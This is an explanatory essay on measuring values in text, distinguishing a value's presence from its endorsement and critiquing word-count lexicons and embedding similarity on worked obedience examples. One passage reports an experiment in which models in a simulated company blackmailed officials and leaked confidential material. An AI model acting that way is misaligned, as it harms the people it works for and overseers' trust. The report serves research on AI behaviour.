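# Telling what a text is about from what it endorses when measuring values

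## What it means for a text to discuss a value or to endorse it

Measuring values in text means working out, from the writing alone, what its author treats as important. Psychologists have done this with sermons. Researchers now do it with the output of language models, the systems that generate text in products such as ChatGPT, and with training corpora, the large collections of writing those models learn from. They use four kinds of method: counting words associated with a value, comparing a text numerically with a description of the value, training a classifier on examples that people have labelled, and prompting another language model to score the text.

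Any of these methods can confuse the topic of a text with the view of its author. An essay against obedience may contain the word "obedience" as often as an essay in favour of it. A method that detects only the topic will give both essays a high score, and a researcher who reads the score as approval will be wrong about one of them. Somebody would notice this mistake with two essays, but it is easy to miss in a hundred thousand model answers because nobody reads more than a sample.

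### Values, and two ways of listing them

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Values are broader than attitudes, which usually concern a particular action or object, so someone can value obedience in general and still object to a school's rule about haircuts. Their importance is relative, so a person who cares about both obedience and independence shows their priorities when the two conflict. Schwartz's definition is about people's lives, so text analysis needs a looser one, in which a value is anything that a person treats or a text presents as worth pursuing or respecting, such as obedience, fairness or freedom.

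Schwartz's scheme has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with values that share similar motives next to each other and values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. Self-direction (independent thought and action) is opposite security, conformity and tradition. Obedience belongs to conformity, which Schwartz describes as subordination to people one deals with often, such as parents, teachers or bosses. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same circle into 19 narrower values and tested them on 6,059 people in ten countries. They split conformity into complying with rules and avoiding upsetting other people, and obedience falls under both. When they sorted older survey items, they put doing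 what one is told under rules, and respecting and obeying one's parents under the interpersonal half. A researcher who wants to score "obedience" with the 19-value list has to pick one or add the two together.

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, starts from moral intuitions instead of life goals. Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, list its five original foundations, each a virtue paired with a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation. The theory describes what people moralise about and takes no position on whether they are right to. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, found that liberals relied mainly on care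 and fairness, while conservatives drew on all five foundations more equally. Because each foundation includes both a virtue and a vice, praise of rebels and praise of obedient soldiers both fall under authority and subversion. A text can therefore discuss that foundation at length while its author rejects its virtues, obedience and deference.

### Presence, stance, endorsement and attribution

A value is present in a text when the text refers to it, whatever the author says about it. Yeste and Rosso (2026) use an exact version of this definition in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* Each of their 74,231 sentences has two marks for each of the 19 values, one for whether the sentence shows the value as attained and one for whether it shows the value as constrained. Each mark is 0, 1 or, if the case is unclear, 0.5. Yeste and Rosso count a value as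 expressed if either mark is above zero, and their "Presence" label is 1 for a sentence that expresses at least one value. Under this rule, "The police restored order" and "The riot destroyed all order" should both count as expressing security. Even separate marks would not show the author's view, since a writer who laments the loss of order presumably values order.

Stance is whether a text supports a stated target, opposes it or does neither. The target can be a value, a policy, a person or a claim. Computational linguists were detecting stances on political targets well before anyone asked about the values of chatbots. The target has to be stated because a single sentence can support self-direction and oppose conformity.

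Endorsement is narrower, and it is what most studies of values are after. A text endorses a value when, in its author's own voice, it treats the value as good or as a reason to act. The phrase "own voice" brings in attribution, the matter of whose view the words state. A journalist who quotes a general on the need for discipline has put a supportive sentence about discipline on the page without supporting it. (Philosophers have a related distinction between use and mention: using words to assert something, as against quoting or referring to them.)

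Some recent studies build part of this distinction into their scoring. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) uses a language model to list which of Schwartz's ten values occur in a text. A second pass then scores each listed value +1 for endorsement, 0 for neutral discussion or −1 for discouragement. Values that don't occur are marked as empty rather than scored 0. Two human annotators who used these labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) of 0.75 for whether a value occurred and 0.81 for the full set of labels. The second figure includes agreement that a value was absent, so it doesn't measure agreement on stance alone, but it suggests that people can distinguish discussion from endorsement when asked to.

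Detecting a value in a text and telling whether the text supports or opposes it also seem to be different skills. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) reports accuracy separately for relevance (whether a value bears on a statement) and valence (whether the statement supports or opposes the value). The model Kaleido was more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on relevance (83.5% to 79.8%) but less accurate on valence (82.5% to 87.5%). Someone who chose between them by relevance accuracy would have picked the model that got valence wrong more often.

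### Six sentences about obedience

The table applies these terms to six short sentences. The stance column gives the author's stance towards children's obedience to their parents, on the most natural reading.

| Sentence | Whose view it states | Author's stance | Contains "obey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children should obey their parents | The author's | Support | Yes |
| Children should not have to obey their parents | The author's | Opposition | Yes |
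| The minister said that children should obey their parents | The minister's | Not stated | Yes |
| Surveys ask whether children should obey their parents | Nobody's | Neutral | Yes |
| Teaching children to obey makes them easy to abuse | The author's | Opposition | Yes |
| When a mother decides, that settles it | The author's | Support | No |

Obedience is present in all six sentences, so a perfect detector of presence would give them all the same mark, even though two of the writers support obedience, two oppose it and two take no side.

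"Children should obey their parents" and "Children should not have to obey their parents" form a minimal pair, meaning two texts that differ in only one feature. They have the same topic and speaker but take opposite stances. Putting "The minister said that" in front of the first sentence attributes the same claim to the minister and leaves the author's own view open. The author can then endorse obedience by adding "and he was right", or oppose it by adding "which is nonsense", without changing the view attributed to the minister.

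Nobody in the survey sentence favours obedience, but somebody in the minister sentence does. A score for the author's stance would be zero for both sentences, so it would not show this difference. That doesn't matter when measuring what an author believes, but it might when measuring what a reader comes across.

The remaining two sentences are harder, and people could reasonably dispute their labels. "Teaching children to obey makes them easy to abuse" contains no "not" and no word of disapproval aimed at obedience. Read literally, it makes a causal claim, which a parent who favours obedience could accept as a known drawback. It reads as opposition because the reader adds the premise that abuse is terrible. "When a mother decides, that settles it" also depends on the reader's interpretation. It treats a mother's decision as binding, which amounts to supporting obedience to her, but the same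 words could describe one household's customs without approving of them.

Texts support values without naming them often enough that some researchers account for this in their instructions. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), a language model labels responses on a scale from strong opposition to strong alignment with a value. The prompt includes an instruction to credit values that a response implies through intent, actions or attitudes, even if the response never names them. The model needs a rule like this to recognize the support in the mother sentence, but the rule also leaves it a lot of discretion.

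A text can't support or oppose a value without touching on it somehow, so stance requires presence, but a value can be present without any stance. The amount of presence can also vary without changing the stance. An author who repeats "children should obey their parents" ten times raises the count tenfold but still takes the same stance.

### How a count of references can reverse a ranking

A researcher who mistakes discussing a value for endorsing it can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose the researcher asks models A and B the same 100 questions about family life and reads every answer.

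| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that support obedience | 30 | 30 |
| Answers that discuss it neutrally | 10 | 5 |
| Answers that oppose it | 20 | 0 |
| Answers that do not refer to it | 40 | 65 |
| **Presence** (all references) | 60 | 35 |
| **Support minus opposition** | 10 | 30 |

Model A ranks above model B by presence, 60 to 35. The models tie at 30 by support alone, and B ranks higher by support minus opposition, 30 to 10. The labels and all of these numbers are correct, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from the presence figures that A values obedience more than B does.

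If *s*, *n* and *o* are the numbers of supporting, neutral and opposing answers, presence is *s* + *n* + *o* and the signed score is *s* − *o*, so presence exceeds the signed score by *n* + 2*o*. Opposing answers count twice in this excess because each one adds a point to presence and takes one from the signed score. The excess is 10 + 40 = 50 for A and 5 for B. A leads by 25 points on presence, but its excess is 45 points larger, so B's signed score is 20 points higher. The two scores are equal only when every answer that refers to the value supports it.

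Presence can also rise while endorsement falls. If A's developer retrains it and 20 answers that previously didn't mention obedience now criticise it, presence rises from 60 to 80 while the signed score falls from 10 to −10. Anyone who read presence as endorsement would wrongly conclude that retraining had made A favour obedience more.

The signed score has its own weakness. It cannot distinguish a model that never mentions obedience from one that praises obedience in half its answers and attacks it in the other half, because both score zero. Reporting the counts of support, neutrality and opposition separately avoids this problem and takes almost no extra work, and anyone can compute either score from the counts.

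### When presence is the right thing to measure

Presence is still the right measure for questions about attention, or salience, meaning which considerations come up and how often. A hospital that wants to know whether a medical assistant ever raises the patient's freedom to refuse treatment needs to count the answers that mention it.

Rakshit and colleagues use presence this way to compare a model's written reasoning with its final reply. They compute three rates for each value. Among cases where the value came up in the reasoning, survival is the share where it also came up in the reply, and suppression is the share where it did not. Emergence is the share of cases without the value in the reasoning where it came up in the reply. In GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, stimulation, power and achievement often came up in the reasoning but were missing from the advice, while security and universalism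 survived more often. Presence is enough to show this pattern, but not whether the attitude toward a value changed between the reasoning and the reply. If the reasoning is favorable to power and the reply is a warning against it, power still counts as surviving.

Detecting whether a value is present is also a sensible first step towards measuring stance. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) describes a two-step procedure for Reddit posts. A first model estimates the probability that a post is relevant to each Schwartz value. If the probability exceeds 0.5, a second model predicts the post's polarity towards that value. The paper argues that earlier work on extracting values neglected polarity and lost much of the possible insight. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) lists the Reddit communities with the strongest signal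 for each value and colours them by stance, green above 0.2 and red below −0.2. The colours are needed because a community can rank near the top for tradition when its members are arguing against it.

Presence is the wrong measure when the conclusion has a direction, such as "this model values obedience more than that one" or "this corpus promotes obedience". *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of profiling models on Schwartz's values. It does not average presence scores with signed scores, because criticism of a value may score high in presence and still be evidence against support.

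### What a model writes and what it does

Even a perfect measure of endorsement would describe only text. People who ask about a model's values usually want to know how it will behave, and what a text endorses is weaker evidence of that than it seems.

Models' value priorities shift when the questions become concrete. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models a standard 40-item values questionnaire and then 1,440 questions in which two values conflict. Conformity, which includes obedience, lost relative priority in nine of the ten models, by an average of about one point on a six-point scale. Tradition and benevolence gained in all ten. The study's judge gives each response a score for how closely it fits a value and a separate endorsement score from −2 to +2. The comparison uses the fit score,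 so it is more direct evidence of priorities than of approval. Still, a researcher who used only the questionnaire would have overestimated how much weight most of these models give conformity when values conflict.

Chetvergov and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings predict its choices. Each model rated possible responses to a situation one at a time, and later chose between pairs of them. Of the 17 model configurations with usable data, ten passed all the checks for a reliable link across four sets of situations. At the median, models chose the response they had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half, compared with 50% by chance. Ratings were loosely connected to choices, and more loosely to spontaneous answers. The rank correlation between a model's value profiles was 0.73 for ratings and choices, and 0.43 for ratings and spontaneous answers.

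Models' advice matches their stated values poorly. Rakshit and colleagues asked four models which values they would encourage in a given situation, and compared the replies with the advice the same models then wrote. On a match score from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.48, compared with about 0.3 for random labels. Having the models reason first lowered the score for three of the four.

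Advice is still text, so to study conduct, researchers have to give the model something to do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), who gave models from several developers harmless business goals in a simulated company and let them send emails and read sensitive information. In some cases, models from every developer resorted to malicious acts such as blackmailing officials or leaking confidential material to competitors. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) contains 4,335 tasks in which values conflict, set in 394 working software environments. It also presents identical items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, to compare the value profile a model shows in its answers with the one it shows in its actions.

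## Counting value words with lexicons

The simplest of the four methods is to count words. A researcher compiles a list of words for each value, called a lexicon or dictionary, and a program counts how many of them occur in a text. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, describe word counting as the most popular way to detect moral foundations automatically, and often the default.

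### From a word list to a score

A word list for obedience might contain "obey", "obedience", "comply" and "duty". A program splits a text into words and looks each one up in the list. An entry can be a whole word or a stem, so that "obey*" matches "obeys", "obeyed" and "obeying". Stems save the work of listing every form, but they can also match unrelated words. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used a dictionary with the stem "win*", which also matches "winter" and "wing", so they wrote out sensible completions by hand. Whole-word entries can miss other forms of the same word. One widely used lexicon contains "deify" but not "deified".

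Longer texts contain more matches, so the program usually divides by length. If *m* of a text's *N* words are on the list, then

score = *m* / *N*

and a 200-word answer with four matches scores 0.02. The division matters a great deal. Across three lexicons, Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of 0.59, 0.72 and 0.98 between the number of matches and the length of the text, and these strong relationships disappeared once they divided by length. The last step is to average the scores for each model or corpus and compare the averages.

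Some lexicons give each word a weight, and the program adds up the weights instead of counting each match as one. For one weighted lexicon, Nguyen and colleagues divided the total by the number of matched words, not the number of words in the text. The result describes the mix of values among the matched words, so a long text with a single match can score as high as one with many matches.

### The main lexicons

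Moral psychologists hand-picked the words in the original Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), which Graham and colleagues used to compare liberal and conservative sermons. *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* counts 156 words and 168 stems in it. Nguyen and colleagues count nearly 600 words, probably because they included the full words that the stems stand for. For the second version, MFD 2.0, the creators started with expert lists and used a word embedding to find similar terms, expanding the dictionary to about 2,000 words.

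Two other lexicons give each word numerical scores. *MoralStrength*, by Araque, Gatti and Kalimeri (2019), used WordNet, a database of related words, to extend the MFD to about 1,000 lemmas (dictionary forms), and crowdsourced ratings of each lemma's moral valence. *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*, by Hopp, Fisher and colleagues, took its words from readers instead of experts. They assigned people a foundation and a news article, and asked them to highlight every passage where that foundation appeared. The 1,010 articles yielded about 3,200 words, each with sentiment scores and a weight between 0 and 1 for each foundation.

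Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020) built the Personal Values Dictionary from Schwartz's theory of values and presented it in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*. They describe it in the subtitle as a tool for investigating "references to basic human values in text", which accurately describes what any of these lexicons can detect.

The moral lexicons overlap little. The MFD and MFD 2.0 share 281 words, less than half of the smaller list, and 89.5% of the eMFD's words appear in neither. Two researchers who both report a score for "authority" may have counted mostly different words.

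### Scoring the six sentences

A lexicon containing only the word "obey" matches five of the six sentences about children and parents. Only one of those five supports obedience, so as a detector of support the lexicon has a precision of 1 in 5. Two of the six sentences support obedience, and the lexicon matches one of them, so its recall is 1 in 2.

Dividing the number of matches by sentence length only appears to help. "Children should obey their parents" scores 1/5, or 0.20, and no other sentence scores above 0.125, so a cutoff of 0.15 would pick out only a supporter. But that sentence scores highest only because it is the shortest one with a match. "I firmly believe that children should obey their parents" is a stronger endorsement but scores 0.11, the same as the sentence about the minister.

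A longer list would not reliably classify the sentence with no match, "When a mother decides, that settles it". Nguyen and colleagues point out that MFD 2.0 assigns "mother" to care and "father" to authority. The sentence would therefore count towards care. With "father" in place of "mother", it would count towards authority, which is the right answer, but only because of a stereotype in the word list.

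### Virtue words and vice words

The moral lexicons have a list of virtue words and a list of vice words for each foundation. *Quantifying moral foundations from various topics on Twitter conversations* (Kaur and Sasahara, 2016) describes virtue words as supporting the foundation and vice words as violating it. For care, "shield" is a virtue word and "kill" is a vice word. In MFD 2.0, "obey" is a virtue word for authority and "disobey" is a vice word, while "harm" is a vice word for care.

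The two lists classify what a word names, not whether the author is for or against it. Someone who writes that a policy harms children uses a vice word because they endorse care. Kaur and Sasahara compared tweets about immorality with the MFD's vice words, using a vector method instead of a plain count. The tweet closest to the care list called something immoral because it kills innocent people, so its author was defending care.

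Vice words indicate a writer's values more reliably for some foundations than for others. Hardly anyone praises cruelty, so a writer who uses the word "cruel" is usually condemning it. But some people praise rebellion and others condemn it, so the word "rebellion" is weak evidence of whether a writer respects authority. In the same Twitter study, the writer of the tweet closest to the authority vice words called it patriotic to expose a government's illegal actions. The writer appeals to the law to defend defying the state, and I doubt two annotators would agree on whether that endorses authority.

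### Attempts to repair the count

Researchers can combine the two lists in different ways. Suppose a lexicon has one virtue word for authority, "obey", and one vice word, "disobey".

| Sentence | Author's stance on obedience | Virtue plus vice | Virtue minus vice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children should obey | Support | 1 | 1 |
| Only cowards obey | Opposition | 1 | 1 |
| Children who disobey should be punished | Support | 1 | −1 |
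| Sometimes it is right to disobey | Opposition | 1 | −1 |

Adding the lists gives every sentence the same score. The total is a reasonable measure of how much a text concerns authority. Nguyen and colleagues merged virtue and vice for their own classifier, arguing that the two terms are loosely defined and vary between cultures, that treating them as positive and negative sentiment lacks a theoretical basis, and that labelling them adds noise.

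Subtracting the vice words gets two of the four sentences wrong, even though the negative numbers it produces make the result look like a signed score. Subtraction does worse on care, where "Beating children is cruel and harms them for life" scores as opposition because it contains two vice words and no virtue words.

In each half of the table, the two sentences have the same matches and the same length but opposite stances. Any formula that uses only the matches and the length gives both sentences the same score, however it weights the words.

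Weights can still improve the detection of a topic. *MoVa* (2025) lists the trained weights for the authority words in MFD 2.0. "Obey" has a weight of 0.167, but "rebellion" (0.070) and "disobedience" (0.068) also have positive weights, slightly above that of "authority" itself (0.065). "Compliance" is slightly negative. These weights make sense for finding texts about authority, since people who write about disobedience are writing about authority, but they would be absurd as a measure of support for it. MoralStrength's valence ratings do have a direction, but each word's rating stays the same whether the author praises or condemns what the word names.

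A different kind of repair is a negation window, in which the program ignores or reverses a match if "not", "never" or a similar word occurs shortly before it. In "Children should not have to obey their parents", "not" comes three words before "obey", so the window must cover at least three words to catch it. Ignoring that match raises precision on the six sentences from 1 in 5 to 1 in 4. The sentences with the minister, the survey and the warning about abuse still count as support because none of them contains a negation. The window also creates new errors. "Children who do not obey should be punished" supports obedience, but a program that reverses the match would score it as opposition.

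### Evidence on validity

Lexicons are not especially good at detecting whether a value is present, either. Nguyen and colleagues tested three of them on tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments that people had labelled for moral foundations. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. All three lexicons did worse than a simple trained classifier (0.76 to 0.81) and the paper's own model, Mformer (0.83 to 0.85). On a separate set of 29,000 short moral rules, the lexicons were often only slightly better than chance. If anything, the comparison favours the eMFD, because the news sentences came from the articles used to build it.

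The choice of method also changed a substantive finding. An earlier study had used MFD 2.0 on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. With MFD 2.0, every foundation except fairness looked prominent in posts about family and marriage. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with Mformer, only loyalty stood out. The two methods gave different results for most of the 47 topics in the earlier study. Mformer also makes mistakes, but it is more accurate than MFD 2.0 on labelled texts, which is a reason to trust it where the two disagree.

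Some evidence supports using lexicons to compare large groups. Using its lexicon, the eMFD, *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary* reports more emphasis on loyalty and authority in Breitbart, a far-right news source, and more on care and fairness in The Huffington Post, on the left. Moral foundations theory predicts these differences. But the eMFD scores measure emphasis, so their agreement with the theory depends on each outlet mostly writing in favour of the values it emphasises.

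The link is weaker for individuals. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) discusses a 2021 study in which Kennedy and colleagues compared people's Facebook posts with their answers to a moral foundations questionnaire. People more concerned about care, fairness and purity used more of the matching words, but there was no such positive relationship for authority and loyalty. Obedience is part of authority, so it is one of the values for which word counts tell us least about what a person believes. Methods that used all of a person's words predicted their moral concerns significantly better than methods that used only the explicitly moral ones.

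Even where word counts correlate with writers' values, the correlation can be small. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, compared word counts with questionnaire scores for the people who wrote 3,641 texts. The correlation between concern for purity and the use of religious words was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between writers. Between loyalty and the use of family words, it was 0.11, which accounts for about 1%.

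After language models polished the texts, some of the links were no longer statistically significant. I would not treat every such loss as important. For example, the correlation between loyalty and words about friends fell only from 0.075 to 0.060. Even before the polishing, that correlation was a weak signal of the author's values.

### Lexicons applied to language models

A lexicon can help measure endorsement if something else indicates whether a value is favored or opposed, as a study by Christian and colleagues shows. They examined whether reward models inherit differences in values from the language models they are built from. Reward models score possible answers, and developers use these scores to train language models. The ten reward models in the study were built from models in Google's Gemma family or Meta's Llama family.

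The researchers treated each lexicon word as a one-word answer to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for something good, such as "the greatest thing ever", and half for something bad, such as "the worst thing ever". They ranked the words by reward and compared the median rank for each value. They took only the virtue words from MFD 2.0 and also used a second dictionary, which covers agency ("success", "freedom") and communion ("love", "friends").

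A one-word answer can't contain a negation or a quotation, and the prompt determines what it means. Someone who answers "obedience" endorses it when asked for the greatest thing and rejects it when asked for the worst. Someone who names one value more often than another as the greatest thing should therefore name it less often as the worst.

Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did as the greatest thing and lower as the worst thing, so they were more favourable to agency. By the same test, Gemma-based models were more favourable to communion and care.

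The difference between models did not reverse for authority words. Llama-based models ranked them higher than Gemma-based models did, both as the greatest thing and as the worst thing. The first result alone looks like a preference for authority. Gemma-based models likewise ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher in both cases. Perhaps some models give these words more reward as answers to any question.

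Evidence of presence is enough to conclude that the base model affects which value words a reward model favours, and this holds for all five foundations on the positive prompts. Concluding that Llama-based models lean towards agency and Gemma-based models towards communion requires evidence of endorsement, and the reversal supports that conclusion. Claiming that Llama-based models value authority more would also require evidence of endorsement, which these results don't provide. The positive prompts alone would not have been enough to distinguish these cases.

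Other studies of model text rely more on the words themselves. Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023), in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, prompted ChatGPT with the names and definitions of Schwartz's values and with questionnaire items, then scored its answers with a value dictionary. These scores can show which values the answers discuss, but a high score is weak evidence of endorsement because a model asked about conformity will probably write about conformity whether or not it favours that value.

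*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) scored the reasons that models gave for their moral judgments. It combined virtue and vice words with embeddings into an "intensity" score, which loses the direction because it involves squaring. Models from xAI used less language of care and fairness than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That finding requires only that the score detect such language. Concluding that the models rely on different moral foundations also requires that they treated care and fairness as reasons for their judgments. This is plausible in a justification, but a model that brought up care in order to dismiss it would score just as high.

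Some tasks only require knowing whether a text involves a value. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had a language model write 4,532 short moral scenarios and used the eMFD to check that each one involved the intended foundations. They rejected 318. A scenario about disobedience can be useful in their test without taking a side, so the word count did not need to detect whether it took one.

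### The case for lexicons

Despite these problems, people still count words, partly because a laptop can score millions of texts without anyone having to train a model or pay for one. The same word list and matching rules will also give the same scores next year, whereas a commercial language model used as a judge may have changed or disappeared by then.

I think the best reason to use a lexicon is that a researcher can see exactly where a score came from. If model A scores higher than model B on authority, the program can list the words responsible and print the sentences around them. A researcher who read fifty of those sentences would often find that they criticised obedience, or that one irrelevant word had produced most of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues found the "father" and "mother" entries this way, by listing the most frequent matches in 6,800 Reddit posts about family. They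 also found a 140-word post that counted as being about authority because it contained "refuse" once.

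## Scoring values by embedding similarity

A lexicon that contains "obey" misses "When a mother decides, that settles it", because the sentence supports obedience without using the word. Embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, can help because they let a researcher measure how similar a text is to a description of obedience even if the two share no words. But an essay attacking obedience is also similar to that description, because it covers the same topic and differs mainly in what it endorses.

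### From a text to a similarity score

An encoder, the model that produces embeddings, splits a text into words and word fragments. It computes a list of numbers for each piece, usually taking the surrounding words into account, and combines these lists into one embedding for the whole text, often by averaging. An embedding typically has a few hundred to a few thousand numbers.

The researcher embeds the text and a description of the value in the same way, then computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, *a* and *b*:

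cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. As with lexicons, the last step is to average the scores for each model or corpus.

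Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for how much a text is about obedience and one for how far it supports obedience. A description of obedience as a virtue might be (4, 1), and an essay against obedience (4, −1). Their cosine similarity is (16 − 1)/17, or 0.88, although they disagree completely. If the first number were 1 instead of 4 in both lists, the similarity would be 0. The score therefore depends on how much of the embedding reflects the topic and how much reflects the stance. (In real embeddings, single numbers rarely have such a neat meaning.)

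### Why texts on the same topic end up close together

An encoder's training determines how much its embeddings reflect what a text is about and how much they reflect what it endorses. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe point out in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) that developers mainly train and test encoders on tasks such as retrieval and textual similarity, which tend to reward placing texts close together when they discuss the same topic or answer a similar query. This is sensible for a search engine, because someone who searches for "should children obey their parents" probably wants essays on both sides.

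*Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers* (Mutaf, Ylandilolu and Atari, 2026) trained an encoder to place a one-sentence summary of each court record closer to that record than to the others in the same batch. Those other records mostly concerned other cases, so the encoder could do well by learning what each case was about. The training did not specifically push apart two texts that made opposite claims about the same case.

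Tests of similarity often don't measure stance either. Mutaf and colleagues also checked whether their encoders gave higher scores to 100 pairs of sentences on the same topic than to 19,800 pairs on different topics. An encoder that ignored stance could get a perfect score on this test. Some developers do train encoders to keep contradictory sentences apart, but much of the training still pushes encoders to group texts by topic.

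### Word lists, questionnaire items and axes

One way to represent a value is distributed dictionary representation, which Garten and colleagues proposed in 2018. *Surveying the Dead Minds* (2024) lists the steps. Experts choose a short list of words for a concept, and the researcher averages the embeddings of those words. The researcher then does the same for all the words in a document and computes the cosine similarity of the two averages. A text about submission can therefore score high on obedience even if "submission" isn't on the list.

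If each word has a fixed embedding, averaging the embeddings ignores word order. "Obedience matters more than freedom" and "Freedom matters more than obedience" therefore get the same score for obedience, whatever words the experts chose.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) avoids this problem by taking the document's embedding from an encoder that reads words in context. It applies the method to texts from language models that imitate people, and treats a higher cosine as stronger expression of a psychological feature. This is safe only if the texts rarely discuss a feature in order to reject it.

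Contextualized construct representation, which Atari and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the word list with whole sentences, usually from a psychological questionnaire. Schwartz's questionnaire includes "It is important to him/her to form his/her views independently." If *q*₁ to *q*ₖ are the items for a value, the score of a document *D* is

score(*D*) = [cos(*D*, *q*₁) + … + cos(*D*, *q*ₖ)] / *k*

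A researcher can embed the whole document, or score each sentence separately and keep the average or the maximum. The maximum is useful when a long document expresses a value only once, but it also lets a single quoted sentence determine the score. Although each item states an endorsement, the method measures how closely a text resembles the item, not whether the writer agrees with it. A text that quotes an item in order to dispute it still resembles the item closely.

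A third approach tries to measure direction by using two opposite anchors. The researcher embeds a statement in favour of the value, *p*, and a statement against it, *q*, and draws an axis from *q* to *p*. The score of a text *x* is its position along this axis. If all the embeddings have length 1, this position is proportional to

*x* · (*p* − *q*) = cos(*x*, *p*) − cos(*x*, *q*)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Whatever *p* and *q* have in common disappears in the subtraction. In the two-number example, (4, 1) minus (4, −1) is (0, 2), so the topic cancels and only the stance remains.

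Real anchors differ in more than stance. If one anchor is "Children should obey their parents" and the other is "Young people need the freedom to choose", the axis also runs from family vocabulary to freedom vocabulary. An essay that complains about the freedom of the young could therefore score as favoring it. A minimal pair reduces this problem but leaves a smaller difference to measure.

In an example from *COMPASS 2.0* (Lin, 2026), a therapy client's utterance had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with a statement describing a good relationship between therapist and client, and 0.71 with the reversed statement. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.03, a small difference that suggests a bad relationship. But a model trained to detect contradiction found that the utterance contradicted the reversed statement, with a score of −0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1.

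Subtraction can also fail when there are more items of one kind than the other. Psychological questionnaires often include reversed items, which scoring rules count negatively. If a text has a similarity of 0.5 with each of eight ordinary items and four reversed ones, adding the ordinary items and subtracting the reversed ones gives 2. If the text discusses the topic more and every similarity rises to 0.6, the total rises to 2.4 without any change of stance. Averaging each set before subtracting would prevent this. Lin found that a previous version of the method, which used this kind of sum to score the bond between client and therapist, mostly tracked how much clients talked about the relationship. Across 786 therapy sessions, the amount of relationship talk accounted for 91% of the variation in the clients' scores.

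Mutaf and colleagues wrote five supporting and five opposing sentences for each questionnaire item, subtracted the opposing average from the supporting one, and compared the resulting scores with experts' labels on about 440 court records. Their best encoder for retrieval ranked the right record first for 92% of summaries. But its AUC was only 0.56 for individualism and 0.53 for collectivism, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and 0.70 for honour. The experts agreed only 55% of the time on collectivism, which may explain part of the poor result, but they agreed 88% of the time on individualism. They labelled only whether each construct was present, so the comparison can't show whether the subtraction recovered anyone's stance.

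Some researchers describe scores from an axis more cautiously. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) places texts between opposed anchor words and calls the result an indicator of "expressed construct salience". Salience refers to how present a construct is in a text, even though the axis has two opposite ends.

### Same-worded opponents and differently worded allies

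Blair and colleagues directly tested whether the similarity between embeddings reflects stance or wording. They wanted to use embeddings in online deliberation, where people write opinions and vote on statements by others. Two texts should then be close together if the writer of one would approve of the other. Scoring values has a similar requirement, because a description of obedience as a virtue should be closer to a text that supports obedience than to one that attacks it.

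Their data came from 11 datasets with 1,462 participants, on topics including abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage. Each test item was a triplet of a participant's own text, a statement they rated more favourably and a statement they rated less favourably. An encoder got the triplet right if the preferred statement was closer to the participant's text, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

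On these natural triplets, the encoder sentence-T5-XL scored 65.2% and BGE-large 59.2%. In a related test, Blair and colleagues sorted statements into fifths by their similarity to a participant's own text. Approval was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the most similar fifth than in the least similar. Taken alone, these results suggest that cosine similarity is a weak but usable measure of agreement.

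GPT-4o then rewrote participants' texts to make 875 hard triplets. Each contained the original text, an "ally" that kept the author's opinion but changed the vocabulary, and an "opponent" that reversed the opinion but kept most of the vocabulary. In one triplet, the original author wanted something to be legal and religion to have "no place in politics". The opponent changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", while the ally said that freedom requires secular legislation. Sentence-T5-XL scored the opponent as more similar to the original (0.87) than the ally (0.82).

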